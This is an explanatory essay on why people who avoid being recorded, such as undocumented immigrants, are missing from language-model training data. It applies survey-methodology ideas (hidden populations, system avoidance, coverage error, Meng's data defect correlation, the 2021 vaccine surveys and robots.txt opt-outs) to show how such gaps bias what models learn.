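# Correcting training data gaps for populations that avoid being recorded

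## People who avoid being recorded

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about people from text. Somebody has to have written that text down, and a developer has to have been able to copy it. Some people stay out of written records on purpose, because a record could get them arrested, deported, fired or disowned. They include undocumented immigrants, people with outstanding warrants, drug users, and gay people in places where being gay is dangerous. Survey researchers have tried for decades to count and question the same people, and the tools they built help to explain what a model's training data lacks, what follows from the lack, and which repairs can work. (Some of the people concerned would rather nobody attempted a repair, and they may be right.)

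An invented but ordinary example is a woman without immigration papers who cleans offices in Houston for cash. Her cousin's name is on the lease. When she has a fever, she waits it out instead of seeing a doctor. She talks to her sister in private voice messages and posts nothing under her own name. A language model could probably have learned very little about her.

Her caution is common. In the fall of 2025, the health policy research organization KFF and The New York Times surveyed immigrants in the United States (KFF, 2025). Of those who were likely undocumented, 48% said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January because of immigration worries, and 78% were concerned that hospitals and other providers would share information with immigration enforcement. They had reason to be concerned, because in June the Trump administration had given the Department of Homeland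 Security data on noncitizens in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. KFF inferred who was likely undocumented, counting anyone who said they were not a citizen and had no green card or valid work or student visa.

### Where a model's text comes from

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers collect and clean data, train a base model on it, and then refine that model for use. Much of the data comes from the web. One main source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), regularly crawls and archives billions of web pages. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. It does not find voice messages, pages behind a login, or anything people only say aloud.

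Developers then filter the text, removing duplicates, harmful material and pages that a scoring program rates as poor. Researchers have since audited such filters to see whose text they remove. Filtering can remove most of a collection. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a small, openly documented model that drew about 80% of its text from the web, kept only the documents in one web collection that a classifier had scored as educational enough, roughly a quarter of the total.

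The remaining text is used for pretraining. The model reads text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, at about four tokens to three English words. It repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, 40% of them from web pages and most of the rest from computer code and scientific or technical material. Someone who wrote a thousand words a day for fifty years would supply about a millionth of the total. The absence of one cleaner in Houston from the data therefore makes no difference to a model, but the absence of nearly everybody in her position might.

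After pretraining, developers tune the model by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. Tuning changes how a model answers and can add knowledge, but few developers are likely to use it to teach a model about undocumented office cleaners, so most of the model's knowledge of them comes from pretraining. A chatbot that can search the web does somewhat better on recent events, but it can't find a first-hand account from a cleaner who has written nothing online.

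A model's training data will still include a lot of text about immigrants who fear deportation, such as news stories on raids, court opinions in deportation cases, agency press releases, and medical papers on delayed care. All of this is third-party text, written about a group by outsiders. First-person text is what members of the group write or say themselves, such as a memoir or a forum post asking which clinics check identification. A newspaper quotation falls in between, because the words are the immigrant's but the reporter selects them. Third-party text can be accurate, but it tends to describe people when an institution has taken an interest in them. A model trained on it can explain the law on emergency care far better than it can explain how an immigrant weighs a fever against the chance of an officer in the waiting room.

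Other groups lose representation at the same stages for other reasons. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), scraping, quality filtering and the later collection of tuning data all tend to favor native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. Deliberate avoidance takes effect before any of these stages, because the text is never written.

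### Hidden populations and system avoidance

*Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) introduced a method of recruiting participants through people they know. It defines a population as hidden if there is no sampling frame, meaning no list or procedure from which to draw a sample, and if publicly acknowledging membership is potentially threatening. Amateur jazz musicians are not hidden in this sense because, although nobody keeps a list of them, they have nothing to fear from admitting that they play. Patients at an HIV clinic may fear exposure a great deal, but they are not hidden either, because the clinic has a list. Heckathorn wrote that standard methods produce low response rates and answers that lack candor when used with hidden populations.

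The sociologist Sarah Brayne introduced the term "system avoidance", which *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014) defines as the practice of avoiding institutions that keep formal records, because the records raise the risk of surveillance and arrest. As evidence of this risk, Brayne cites Operation Talon, in which people with outstanding warrants got a call about a problem with their food stamps, or a bonus, and found a sheriff's officer waiting at the welfare office. The operation led to more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006. In *Surveillance, System Avoidance, and the Health of People Formerly Incarcerated*, Pires de Vasconcelos cites more recent research on mental health facilities that share information with criminal justice agencies.

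Until then, the evidence for avoidance had come mostly from ethnographers, who spent long periods with small numbers of people. Brayne looked for it in two national surveys of young Americans. Her main source was Add Health (n = 15,170), whose participants were then 18 to 26. She also used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, or NLSY97 (n = 8,894 in the article's abstract, 8,984 in its data section). About 19% of the Add Health sample had had some contact with the criminal justice system, from a police stop to prison. Brayne asked whether these people were more often missing from institutions that must keep records (clinics and hospitals, banks, schools, formal employers) and from two kinds that don't have to, volunteer associations and religious groups.

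People who get arrested differ from people who do not, so she compared them in three ways. The first controlled for background and self-reported behavior, including theft, drug use, gang membership and impulsiveness. The second paired each person who had been through an arrest or worse with a similar person who had not. The third followed the same people over time, which removes the effect of traits that don't change. An odds ratio of 1.31 means the odds were 31% higher among people with criminal justice contact, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

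| What the person went without | Odds ratio, any contact | Matched pairs: contact / no contact | Odds ratio, same person over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed medical care | 1.31* | 32.1% / 28.2%* | 1.48* |
| Bank account | 1.19* | 41.0% / 30.1%* | 1.90* (NLSY97) |
| School or work | 1.31* | 15.7% / 12.6%* | 1.41* (work only) |
| Volunteering | 0.91 | 74.8% / 75.3% | 0.92 |
| Religious group activities | 1.08 | 83.7% / 81.8% | 1.07 |

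*Results from Brayne; an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.*

Much of the argument depends on the last two rows, which show that people who had been in trouble with the police had not dropped out of choirs and volunteer work. They should have if they were people who join nothing, or if an arrest sours people on institutions in general. A church group does not ask for state identification at the door, and no law requires it to keep a file on whoever comes, so the pattern is what one would expect if people are avoiding being recorded.

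The argument is good but has weaknesses. The contrast with volunteering is clear, but the one with religious groups is less so, because 1.08 is not far from the 1.19 for bank accounts. The margins of error are too large for the first comparison to firmly separate them. Public assistance fits the argument less well. Welfare offices keep detailed records, and officers made arrests in them during Operation Talon, yet in supplementary analyses Brayne found no sign that people with police contact avoided food stamps or cash aid. She suggests that welfare may work differently from the other institutions; perhaps hunger also outweighs fear. Avoidance also did not grow with the seriousness of the contact. People whom police had only stopped had 33% higher odds of going without needed care, while the difference was not significant for those who had been in prison or jail.

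The surveys also contain no question about motive, so Brayne inferred the fear of records. A survey is itself an institution that keeps records, so the people who avoid records most are not in Add Health, which by her reasoning makes the estimates too low.

### Other explanations

Remster and Kramer (2018), in *Race, space, and surveillance*, returned to the Add Health data to test a rival idea, that some young men respond to the police by becoming politically active. They found avoidance among men of all races who had police contact, and little evidence that it varied by place. They also found that low-level contact was associated with activism, and that among men with contact, men of color were more likely to volunteer than white men. This complicates Brayne's reading of the volunteering result, since a flat average could conceal some people who withdrew and others who joined something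 because of their contact with the police.

A stronger challenge comes from research on administrative burden, the paperwork, fees, waiting and confusion that keep people from services they want and are entitled to. *Bounded Engagement and Institutional Interdependency* (Denver, Navarro and Brunson, 2026) draws on interviews with 97 formerly incarcerated adults in Massachusetts about banks, doctors and jobs. Most interviews lasted between one and a half and three hours. Of those interviewed, 98% used formal medical care, 59% had a bank account and 31% had a formal job. Only two people had no tie to any of the three. One of them, called Aaron in the paper, had run up debts with several banks before prison and could not get a new account. He also needed three trips to the motor vehicle registry to get an identification card. On a short questionnaire, Aaron would look like someone who avoids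 institutions. Avoidance in Brayne's sense occurred chiefly among people who feared that a court would take part of their wages, but it was rare and did not spread between institutions.

The medical figure is partly due to Massachusetts enrolling eligible prisoners in public insurance shortly before release. That favors the burden explanation, since removing paperwork should not reassure anyone who is afraid of being on file. But everyone in the study had agreed to a recorded interview on a university campus, and 42 of the 97 were recruited through a city office for returning prisoners. The researchers recruited the others by flyer, radio and word of mouth to offset this, which probably helped, but someone determined to leave no trace would not have answered a flyer either. Former prisoners also have less to hide, because the state already knows who they are and where they have been, while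 it may not know either of these things about the cleaner in Houston.

The motive is easier to establish for immigrants, because KFF asked about it. Among all immigrants who had skipped or postponed care, 63% cited cost or lack of insurance and 19% cited immigration concerns. Fear is a bigger obstacle for those who are likely undocumented, as the 48% shows. The share of this group who had avoided food, housing or health programs to keep from drawing attention to someone's immigration status rose from 27% in 2023 to 46% in 2025.

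Some of them were also avoiding church, which does not fit Brayne's scheme. They probably did so because the administration had lifted a policy limiting arrests in hospitals, churches and schools. *Don't take me to the hospital*, a KRGV report on Texas, describes this change. Someone who is afraid of going to a place, but not of being recorded, can still write freely at home.

None of this evidence measures text, so any effect on training data has to be inferred. Medical charts and bank statements are not on the public web, so a person who avoids a clinic does not directly remove a page from Common Crawl, but avoidance can leave gaps in the records that other people write from. KRGV reports that dozens of Texas hospitals recorded no undocumented patients, in figures that count only patients who identify themselves as such. These patients may have stayed home, or they may have come without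 disclosing their status. Either way, journalists and epidemiologists who work from those records have no such patients to write about, so even third-party text about them becomes scarcer. People who are afraid of a hospital form may also be afraid of posting under their own names, but Brayne had no data on that.

### Few, offline, or short of written text

People who aren't concealing themselves can still be missing from text because their group is small. Smith (2012), in *Surveying Hard-to-Reach Populations in Comparative Perspective*, uses "rare" for small groups and "hidden" for socially concealed ones, and a group can easily be one without being the other. Only a few hundred people have been to space, but there is plenty of text about them on the web. Undocumented immigrants in the United States are a hidden group, yet Smith put their number at around 11 million.

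A group may also lack the means to be heard. Smith notes that poor people are less likely to have a telephone or to read well, and that nomads are hard to find. Practical remedies include sending an interviewer, reading the questions aloud and extending the network. These would not help with the cleaner in Houston, who already has a smartphone and uses it all day.

Language is a third reason people can be missing from training data without avoiding being recorded. In *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, Khanna and Li (2025) point out that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that feed language models, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, is well represented. They attribute the gap to colonial history and a lack of investment.

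One way to tell these cases from avoidance is to ask whether the gap would shrink if the danger disappeared. After an amnesty, many undocumented people would start signing their names to things, but Javanese would be no better represented. People often have several of these problems at once, and *Defining hard-to-survey populations* (2014) allows for this by sorting the difficulties according to the step of a survey they disrupt: sampling, identifying, finding, persuading or interviewing people. An undocumented farm worker who speaks mainly an indigenous language and has no internet at home could be hard to survey at every step, and a connection would solve only part of the problem.

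### Three harder cases

A closeted gay man who posts every night on an anonymous forum belongs to a hidden population by Heckathorn's definition, because no list includes him and exposure could ruin him. If the forum is public, a crawler still copies his posts, and a model may learn a lot from them. He withholds the link between the posts and his name, which a developer does not need, although a survey researcher would need it or at least some other way to reach him. The developer's problem is that nobody can tell how many such men wrote the posts, or how they differ from the men who read every thread and never write.

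A sex worker who advertises online under a working name can be found by clients while staying hidden from the tax office. Her system avoidance is selective, rather like that of the low-income mothers in a study by Fong that Denver and colleagues discuss. Those mothers kept taking their children to doctors and schools but were careful about what they revealed there. The advertisement counts as first-person text if she wrote it and as third-party text if a manager did, and the page may not show who wrote it. It gives prices, hours and a persona, in wording she may have chosen with the police in mind. A corpus could hold thousands of such pages but next to nothing about violence, debt or health. A survey might not fill the gap because, as Smith observes, sex workers may deny the work when asked.

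A man in prison, by contrast, has been described at length in police reports, charges, court opinions and local news. Other people wrote nearly all of this text, and he has little or no internet access through which to respond. General surveys miss him too, because they sample households and he no longer lives in one. He may have practiced system avoidance before his arrest and may do so again after release, but he is not doing so now. He is also not hidden in Heckathorn's sense. Unlike undocumented office cleaners in Houston, he is on a complete list, kept by the prison, from which a researcher with the warden's permission could draw a random sample.

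## Coverage error and what it does to an estimate

The prison's list makes a good sampling frame because every prisoner is on it once and nobody else is. Most frames don't meet this standard. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* defines coverage error as the error that arises when the entries on a frame do not match one to one with the members of the target population, which is everyone a study is meant to describe. The most common problem is that people are missing from the frame, but a frame can also include outsiders or list the same person twice. A public forum for undocumented immigrants would probably have all three problems if it were used as a frame. Most undocumented immigrants never post there, some people who do post are only pretending to be undocumented, and a few have several accounts.

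In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who have reason to fear records, 2,000 write publicly, and 70% of them trust clinics. The other 8,000 write nothing public, and 30% of them trust clinics. In total, 1,400 writers and 2,400 others trust clinics, so the true figure for the group is 38%. An estimate based only on the writers would be 70%.

*Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, 2001) lists sampling, nonresponse, measurement and processing error alongside coverage error. Suppose a researcher has a list of the 2,000 writers. If she picks 100 at random and gets 74 who trust clinics instead of 70, she has sampling error, which a larger sample would reduce. If she asks all 2,000 and the 900 who reply differ from the rest, she has nonresponse error. A writer who distrusts clinics but claims otherwise, in case an official is reading,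 adds measurement error, and a typing mistake in recording the answers adds processing error. She could avoid all four and still get an estimate of 70%, because the 8,000 were never on her list.

Coverage error and nonresponse are harder to tell apart in text data, because nobody sends out a questionnaire. A man who reads a forum every night but never posts is a bit like someone who got the survey and threw it away, while the cleaner in Houston, who has never visited the forum, is like someone who never got it. Neither leaves any text for a crawler to copy, and both count as uncovered in the example.

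### The size of the bias

Coverage bias depends on two things, which Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025), in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, describe as the proportion of the population that the frame misses and the difference between the people it covers and the people it does not:

bias = share not covered × (mean of the covered − mean of the uncovered)

In the example this is 0.8 × (70% − 30%), or 32 points, which is the gap between 70% and 38%.

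Because the formula is a product, the bias disappears if either part is zero. If writers and non-writers were equally likely to own a bicycle, the writers would give the right figure for bicycles even with 80% of the group missing. Gaia and colleagues therefore treat coverage bias as varying from question to question within the same survey. They compared internet users with everyone else in Europe between 2010 and 2019 and found that the bias was more pronounced for age, education and life satisfaction and negligible for some other variables. They also cite an American study of 542 variables. People offline made up less than a tenth of the population in that study, but leaving them out would have biased more than 100 of the variables by at least 5%. Researchers in an Australian study found differences on more than half of their variables but judged them minor on average.

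The amount of training text from a group is therefore a poor guide to the harm a shortage causes. A model trained on almost no text by undocumented cleaners might be right about how to clean an office but badly wrong about when a cleaner with a fever would see a doctor.

Both parts of the formula are hard to estimate for a hidden population. The Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* explains that the bureau can check how much of a group the American Community Survey has reached by dividing the survey's estimate of the group's size by an independent estimate. For people who avoid records, a reliable independent count seldom exists. The difference between covered and uncovered people is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what the uncovered people think. If we knew only that 2,000 of the 10,000 write, and that 70% of the writers trust clinics, the true share who trust clinics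 could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the others do, to 94%, if all of them do.

### Why people are missing

Narrowing that range requires an assumption about why people are missing. In the easiest case they are missing completely at random, so their absence has nothing to do with who they are or what they think. If all 10,000 people had posted and a data center fire had then destroyed the accounts of a random 8,000, about 38% of the writers whose accounts survived would trust clinics.

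Data are called missing at random when absence can depend on characteristics the researcher knows, but doesn't depend on the answer among people who share those characteristics. *nonprobsvy* (2025), which describes a software package for surveys without random samples, writes the condition as P(R = 1 | x, y) = P(R = 1 | x), where R is 1 for a person who is in the data, x is the known characteristics and y is the answer. Suppose that 1,500 of the writers and 2,000 of the non-writers are under 35, and that 90% of younger people and 10% of older people trust clinics, whether they write or not. Trust is still 70% among writers, 30% among non-writers and 38% overall. But now young writers can represent young people who don't write, and older writers can represent older people who don't. A researcher who knew that 35% of the group was under 35 could give the older writers more weight and recover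 the 38% exactly from the text she already had.

Data are missing not at random when people's absence from the data is still related to their answers after the analyst has adjusted for everything she knows. Suppose age makes no difference, and some people avoid writing online and distrust clinics because writing online and visiting a clinic both leave a record. If 70% of writers and 30% of non-writers in every age group trust clinics, weighting the writers by age would still give 70%.

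System avoidance makes this last case the likely one. In Brayne's surveys, people who had been in contact with the police stayed away from clinics and banks more often than people of similar background and behavior, so a researcher who knew only their background would have missed the difference. The writers' text can't show whether silent people of the same age think differently, because it doesn't contain their views. Even official statisticians have to make an assumption about the people they miss. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026), which adjusts Uruguay's 2023 census for people it missed, assumes that, after accounting for known characteristics, their absence is unrelated to the answers they would have given, and concedes that this may not hold exactly.

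Weighting also requires every kind of person to have some chance of entering the data. A person's weight is one divided by that chance, so a one-in-five chance gives a weight of five, a one-in-a-hundred chance gives a weight of 100, and a zero chance gives no defined weight. This requirement applies to groups more than to individuals. The cleaner in Houston may never write a word in public, but if some people in her position do, and feel as she does, their text can represent her. If nobody in her position writes, weighting can't correct for their absence. *Adjustment for Biased Sampling Using NHANES Derived Propensity Weights* (2021) makes the same point about subpopulations that a study never reached.

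This problem can arise even when data are missing at random. *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024) simulated a sample that excluded everyone whose chance of inclusion was in the lowest quarter, much as an online survey excludes people without internet access. Absence depended only on known characteristics, but the exclusion still affected results for an outcome that had a non-linear relation to them. Estimating that outcome for the excluded people means extending the relation beyond the observed data, which is less certain for a curve than for a straight line.

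### Why more of the same text does not help

Suppose a developer has text from 200 of the writers, picked at random, and then collects text from the other 1,800. The estimate stays at about 70%, which is still wrong by 32 points, but the usual margin of error shrinks from about 6 points to 2 if the developer treats the writers as a random sample of the group.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed the problem as an identity:

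error = correlation between being recorded and the answer × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation

Here f is the share of the population that is recorded, and the standard deviation measures how much answers vary across the population. The correlation, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is also taken over the whole population, including people whose answers were not recorded. The identity holds for any dataset, however it was produced, as long as the recorded answers are true.

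In the example, 14% of the group both write and trust clinics. If writing and trust were unrelated, the figure would be 20% × 38%, or 7.6%. The excess of 6.4 points is the covariance of the two, and dividing it by the recorded share of 20% gives the 32 points of bias. Meng's identity splits that covariance into a correlation and two standard deviations. In the example, the correlation is about 0.33, the square root is 2 and the standard deviation of trust is 0.49, which multiply to 0.32 again. When everyone on the frame is recorded, Meng's identity is the coverage formula in another form.

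Its advantage is that it allows a comparison with random sampling. In a simple random sample the correlation is not exactly zero, but its typical size is about one divided by the square root of the population, or 0.01 for a group of 10,000. The writers' 0.33 is some 33 times as large. Meng turns this into an effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give the same mean squared error. To a close approximation it is f/(1 − f) divided by the square of the correlation, and for the example it is 0.25 ÷ 0.109, or 2.3. The 2,000 writers are worth about two people drawn at random. (The older effective sample size due to Kish accounts only for the loss of precision from uneven weights and, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, ignores selection bias altogether.)

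If the group were a thousand times larger, with 10 million people, 2 million writers and the same percentages, the correlation would still be 0.33 and the writers' answers would still be only about as accurate as a random sample of two people. In a large population, a much weaker correlation can do similar damage. Using a poll from the 2016 American presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between saying one would vote for Donald Trump and being in the data. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million eligible voters would have been about as accurate as answers from 400 chosen at random. Meng concludes that more data can make us more confident in a wrong estimate.

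In the example, a random sample of 100 people from the whole group would typically give an estimate within about 5 points of the truth, far closer than the estimate from all 2,000 writers, but nobody can draw that sample without a list of the group. A developer also can't calculate the correlation from the text, because everyone in it has been recorded. Meng could estimate it for voters because the election provided the true result.

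Others have since extended the argument to machine learning. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) applies Meng's identity to training data and warns that adding more can mislead a developer. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), about data that companies collect passively from users, also finds that adding data is a very inefficient way to fix sampling problems.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

The best-known real case comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers could check surveys of vaccine uptake against the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with that count. By May 2021, a survey that recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 answers a week was overestimating the share of vaccinated adults by 17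 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 answers a wave, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 answers was 4 points too high, and its margins of error had included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. By Meng's measure, the 250,000 Facebook answers in April were less informative than a random sample of 10 people.

Undercoverage accounts for some of this. The Household Pulse could reach only the roughly 81% of households for which the Bureau had a phone number or email address, while Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. When Bradley and colleagues dropped the 21 offline people from one wave of the Ipsos poll, its estimate rose by half a point, away from the truth. Undercoverage would be expected to push the estimate in that direction, but the effect is too small to explain why the big surveys did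 so much worse. Much of the remaining error may come from who chose to answer. The Household Pulse weighted its answers by education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May, so those characteristics did not explain who was missing. The correlation that Bradley and colleagues calculated also includes the effect of any false answers. Their paper is therefore better evidence for Meng's warning about large datasets than for the harm done by coverage error in particular.

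Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise for India in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. About 40% of adults there were active on Facebook, compared with 87% in the United States, and three-quarters of the Indian users were men.

| Survey | Answers | Median error, in points | Worth in random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, India | 25,000 a week | 38.5 | 2 |
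| CVoter telephone survey, India | 2,700 a week | 16.0 | 9 |
| Facebook, United States | 250,000 a week | 12.9 | 15 |
| Axios-Ipsos, United States | 1,000 a wave | 1.0 | 859 |

*Medians from Yang and colleagues, for periods in 2021 when the two countries had similar vaccination rates.*

Random selection does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The CVoter survey picked people at random and weighted them by age, gender, education, income, social group and whether they lived in the countryside, but it was still 16 points off. Yang and colleagues suspect that nonresponse caused the error.

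Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the American Facebook survey, objected in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination but said it was designed to track changes and compare places, not to measure levels. An earlier draft by Bradley and colleagues had estimated that the survey was as informative as a random sample of 20 people, and they pointed out that 20 people cannot rank 50 states. In their simulation, it took a random sample of nearly 4,000 to rank the states as well as the survey did in late March 2021, when its ranking was close to its worst.

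The same draft had already noted that the big surveys also overstated how fast vaccination was rising, and Bradley and colleagues kept that point in their later version. Both sides are partly right. Yang and colleagues found that for week-to-week changes, the American Facebook answers were worth about 10,000 random ones, far fewer than 250,000 but far more than 15.

A constant bias cancels when one week's figure is subtracted from another's. In the group of 10,000, if trust in clinics fell by 10 points among writers and non-writers alike, the writers' figure would show the fall correctly. But if a series of raids frightened only the non-writers, and their trust fell from 30% to 10%, the true figure would drop from 38% to 22% while the writers' figure stayed at 70%. KFF's 2023 and 2025 surveys suggest that this kind of fear can change quickly.

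### Whether a corpus is a sample

A survey researcher chooses a population and then samples people from it, whereas a developer copies what a crawler can find, and nobody has to say whom the data represents. The two can still be compared without random selection, since Meng's identity applies to any way of recording people. The unstated population is a more serious problem, because without one the recorded share, the true figure and the bias are all undefined.

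A survey also usually has one set of answers per person, whereas a corpus has many pages from some people and none from others. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 writers are heavy posters who produce half the group's text, and only 50 of them trust clinics, compared with 1,350 of the other 1,800. Seventy percent of writers still trust clinics, but if the heavy posters all write about the same amount, and so do the others, only half of the text comes from people who do. Trust in clinics in this example is therefore 50% by text and 70% by writer, compared with 38% by person.

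Third-party text fits the survey comparison worst, because it is like asking the neighbors about someone. The people it describes are in a sense covered. The likely problem is measurement error, since an outsider may have misunderstood them or met them only on the day of an arrest. The coverage formula is meant for first-person text.

Choosing a population means deciding what it takes for a corpus to represent people fairly. *The representativeness of LISS, an online probability panel* (2023) states that there is no universally accepted definition of a representative survey, and uses one in which every member of the population has an equal chance of inclusion. A language model has at least three possible targets.

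| Target | What it means in the example | Correction it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Text in proportion to people | Four-fifths of the text represents people who now write nothing | New text from non-writers, or more weight for writers who resemble them |
| Text in proportion to writers | Each of the 2,000 writers counts equally, however much they post | A limit on text per author, and removal of duplicates |
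| Equal model accuracy for each group | The model makes mistakes about non-writers no more often than about writers | Tests on both groups, then more text wherever the model does worse |

These corrections can work against each other. A developer who limited the amount of text from heavy posters would move the figure in the text from 50% to 70%, further from the 38% that is true of the whole group. The limit would still be right if the aim were a fair picture of the people who write. Survey researchers sometimes settle for a similar aim. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) cites the statistician Richard Valliant's recommendation to exclude from the population under study any groups known to have no chance of taking part. This is honest, but the excluded people will still ask chatbots questions, and others will ask about them.

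Matching each group's share of the text to its share of the population would give the right overall figure in the example, if the non-writers' text were available or other writers could fairly stand in for them. It would help a small group less. In a country of 10 million, the 10,000 people would account for a thousandth of the text, which may be too little for a model to learn much about them. Making the model as accurate about them as about larger groups could require several times that share.

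Equal accuracy probably matters most to an immigrant who asks a chatbot whether a clinic will report her. It is also the hardest target to check, because testing it requires correct answers about people who have left few records. A developer could reach it by making the model worse for everyone else, so it only makes sense together with a minimum standard.

### A model is not an average

The figure of two people applies only to a plain average of the writers and does not measure how much a model has learned about the group. Reinhart and Tibshirani complained that Meng's framework covers only estimates of a population average, and Meng wrote that extending it to other quantities was in general an open problem. A chatbot does not normally report an average. When someone asks it what an undocumented woman with a fever should do, it produces an answer for that situation rather than averaging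 all the opinions of clinics in its training data.

Pretraining does involve averages. At each point in a text, it moves the model's probabilities toward the frequencies with which different words come next in similar passages. A frequency is an average of ones and zeros, one when the word appears and zero when it does not, so Meng's identity applies, with passages instead of people as the population. If the people who post are also the ones who would finish a sentence about having a fever with a trip to the clinic, the model will tend to finish it that way too.

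A prompt that describes the woman as 45, undocumented and living in Houston can help, because those details serve the same purpose as the known characteristics in a survey. If data are missing at random, a lopsided corpus could still yield a fair answer, because people who fit the description and write resemble those who fit it but don't write. But if data are missing not at random, the same bias remains within this group, since those who write are less fearful than those who don't.

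Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, proves that under certain conditions a language model can predict people's average response to a question about as well as any method could. One of the conditions is that the training data represent the population well enough, so the result does not solve the problem of coverage error. The paper's term for "representation bias" refers to the limits of what a model can express, not to people missing from the data.

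The comparison with a sample fails most clearly for published facts. In a plain average of documents, one KFF report would count no more than one forum post, but a model can give the report much more influence. It could repeat KFF's figure for avoided medical care without any first-person text from people who stayed away. But a survey covers only what its designers thought to ask, and a model can't learn from KFF's figures which clinic the cleaner's sister says is safe, or how high a fever has to get before she goes.

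## How text by and about these groups is lost before training

Suppose the cleaner in Houston finally goes to a clinic with her fever, and nobody there asks for her papers. Many people in her position would like to know that. For a language model to learn it from her, she has to write it on a public page, the site has to allow crawlers, a crawler has to fetch the page, and a developer has to keep the text. Her words can be lost at any of these steps, and different people are responsible for each.

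### Words that stay private

Most likely she tells her sister in a voice message, so no text exists. That is her decision, and no developer can recover what she said by crawling or filtering differently.

She might instead write about the clinic in a private group for cleaners. The text then exists, but a crawler can't reach it. She and the platform are both responsible, since she chose a closed group and the platform put it behind a login. Unless the messages are encrypted, the platform's owner still has a copy, so the text is missing only for others.

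She could also post in public, in words that outsiders would misread. If her friends call immigration officers "the cousins", any crawler can copy a post saying that the cousins never visit a certain clinic. The text survives, but its meaning may not. A model can connect the cousins with immigration officers only if other pages make the connection, and the people likeliest to spell it out in public are journalists and the police. Coded text is also hard to audit. Researchers who check filters usually find people by searching for names or a fixed list of terms, and they would not count her post as one about immigrants. (Other in-group language goes missing later, because a classifier can mistake queer slang for abuse.)

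### Sites that turn crawlers away

If someone in one of these groups posts on an open forum, the site may have a robots.txt file that lists crawlers by name and states which pages each may fetch. Compliance is voluntary. Common Crawl states that its crawler, CCBot, obeys the file. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites research from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also obeyed it. Blocking became more common after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that it would respect these files. By September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler, and 9.5% completely blocked CCBot.

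The cleaner has no say in this, because the file belongs to whoever runs the forum, who may never have looked at it. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) measured how many sites opt out of AI training and who wrote the opt-out. Working from Common Crawl's complete lists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains, the study reached 3,445,751 sites in October 2026. The share with an opt-out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

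A list made by Common Crawl is a poor sampling frame for measuring opt-outs, because sites that block CCBot seldom get onto it. The Slovak registry publishes all 493,505 registered Slovak domains, so Lawenda drew 10,000 of them at random as a benchmark. Of the 7,787 that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on Common Crawl's list. About 74% of the reachable sites were not on the list, and 4.78% of these opted out, so the coverage formula gives a bias of 0.74 × (2.94% − 4.78%), or about −1.4 points. An estimate based on the list therefore misses about a third of the opt-outs.

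Sites that name CCBot in their files explain nearly all of this difference. They made up 2.75% of the sites not on the list and 0.35% of those on it, while other opt-outs were about equally common in both groups. Lawenda concedes that the result is nearly true by definition, since a crawler can't record a site that blocks it, but the registry sample shows how much the exclusion matters.

Lawenda also compared the files with templates that website companies supply to their customers. These companies' default settings accounted for 78% of opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list, 15% to 20% in the other three countries, and 30% in the random Slovak sample. Most of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Its default settings allow search engines and forbid AI training, which Lawenda confirmed by opening a trial shop in November 2026. Between 60%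 and 95% of a company's sites carry an opt-out when the company sets it by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners have to switch it on.

An opt-out is therefore weak evidence of what a site's owner wanted, and weaker evidence of what the people who posted there wanted. The lack of an opt-out is equally weak evidence, because most owners keep the default settings.

The two common kinds of opt-out also cause losses at different points. Shoptet's line is a request that developers not train on a page, but it lets Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, fetch the page. The text therefore enters Common Crawl and is lost only if a developer honors the request, as European law requires. The file that the internet company Cloudflare offers its customers blocks CCBot. Of the 47 sites in the Slovak sample that used Cloudflare's file, 46 were missing from Common Crawl's list.

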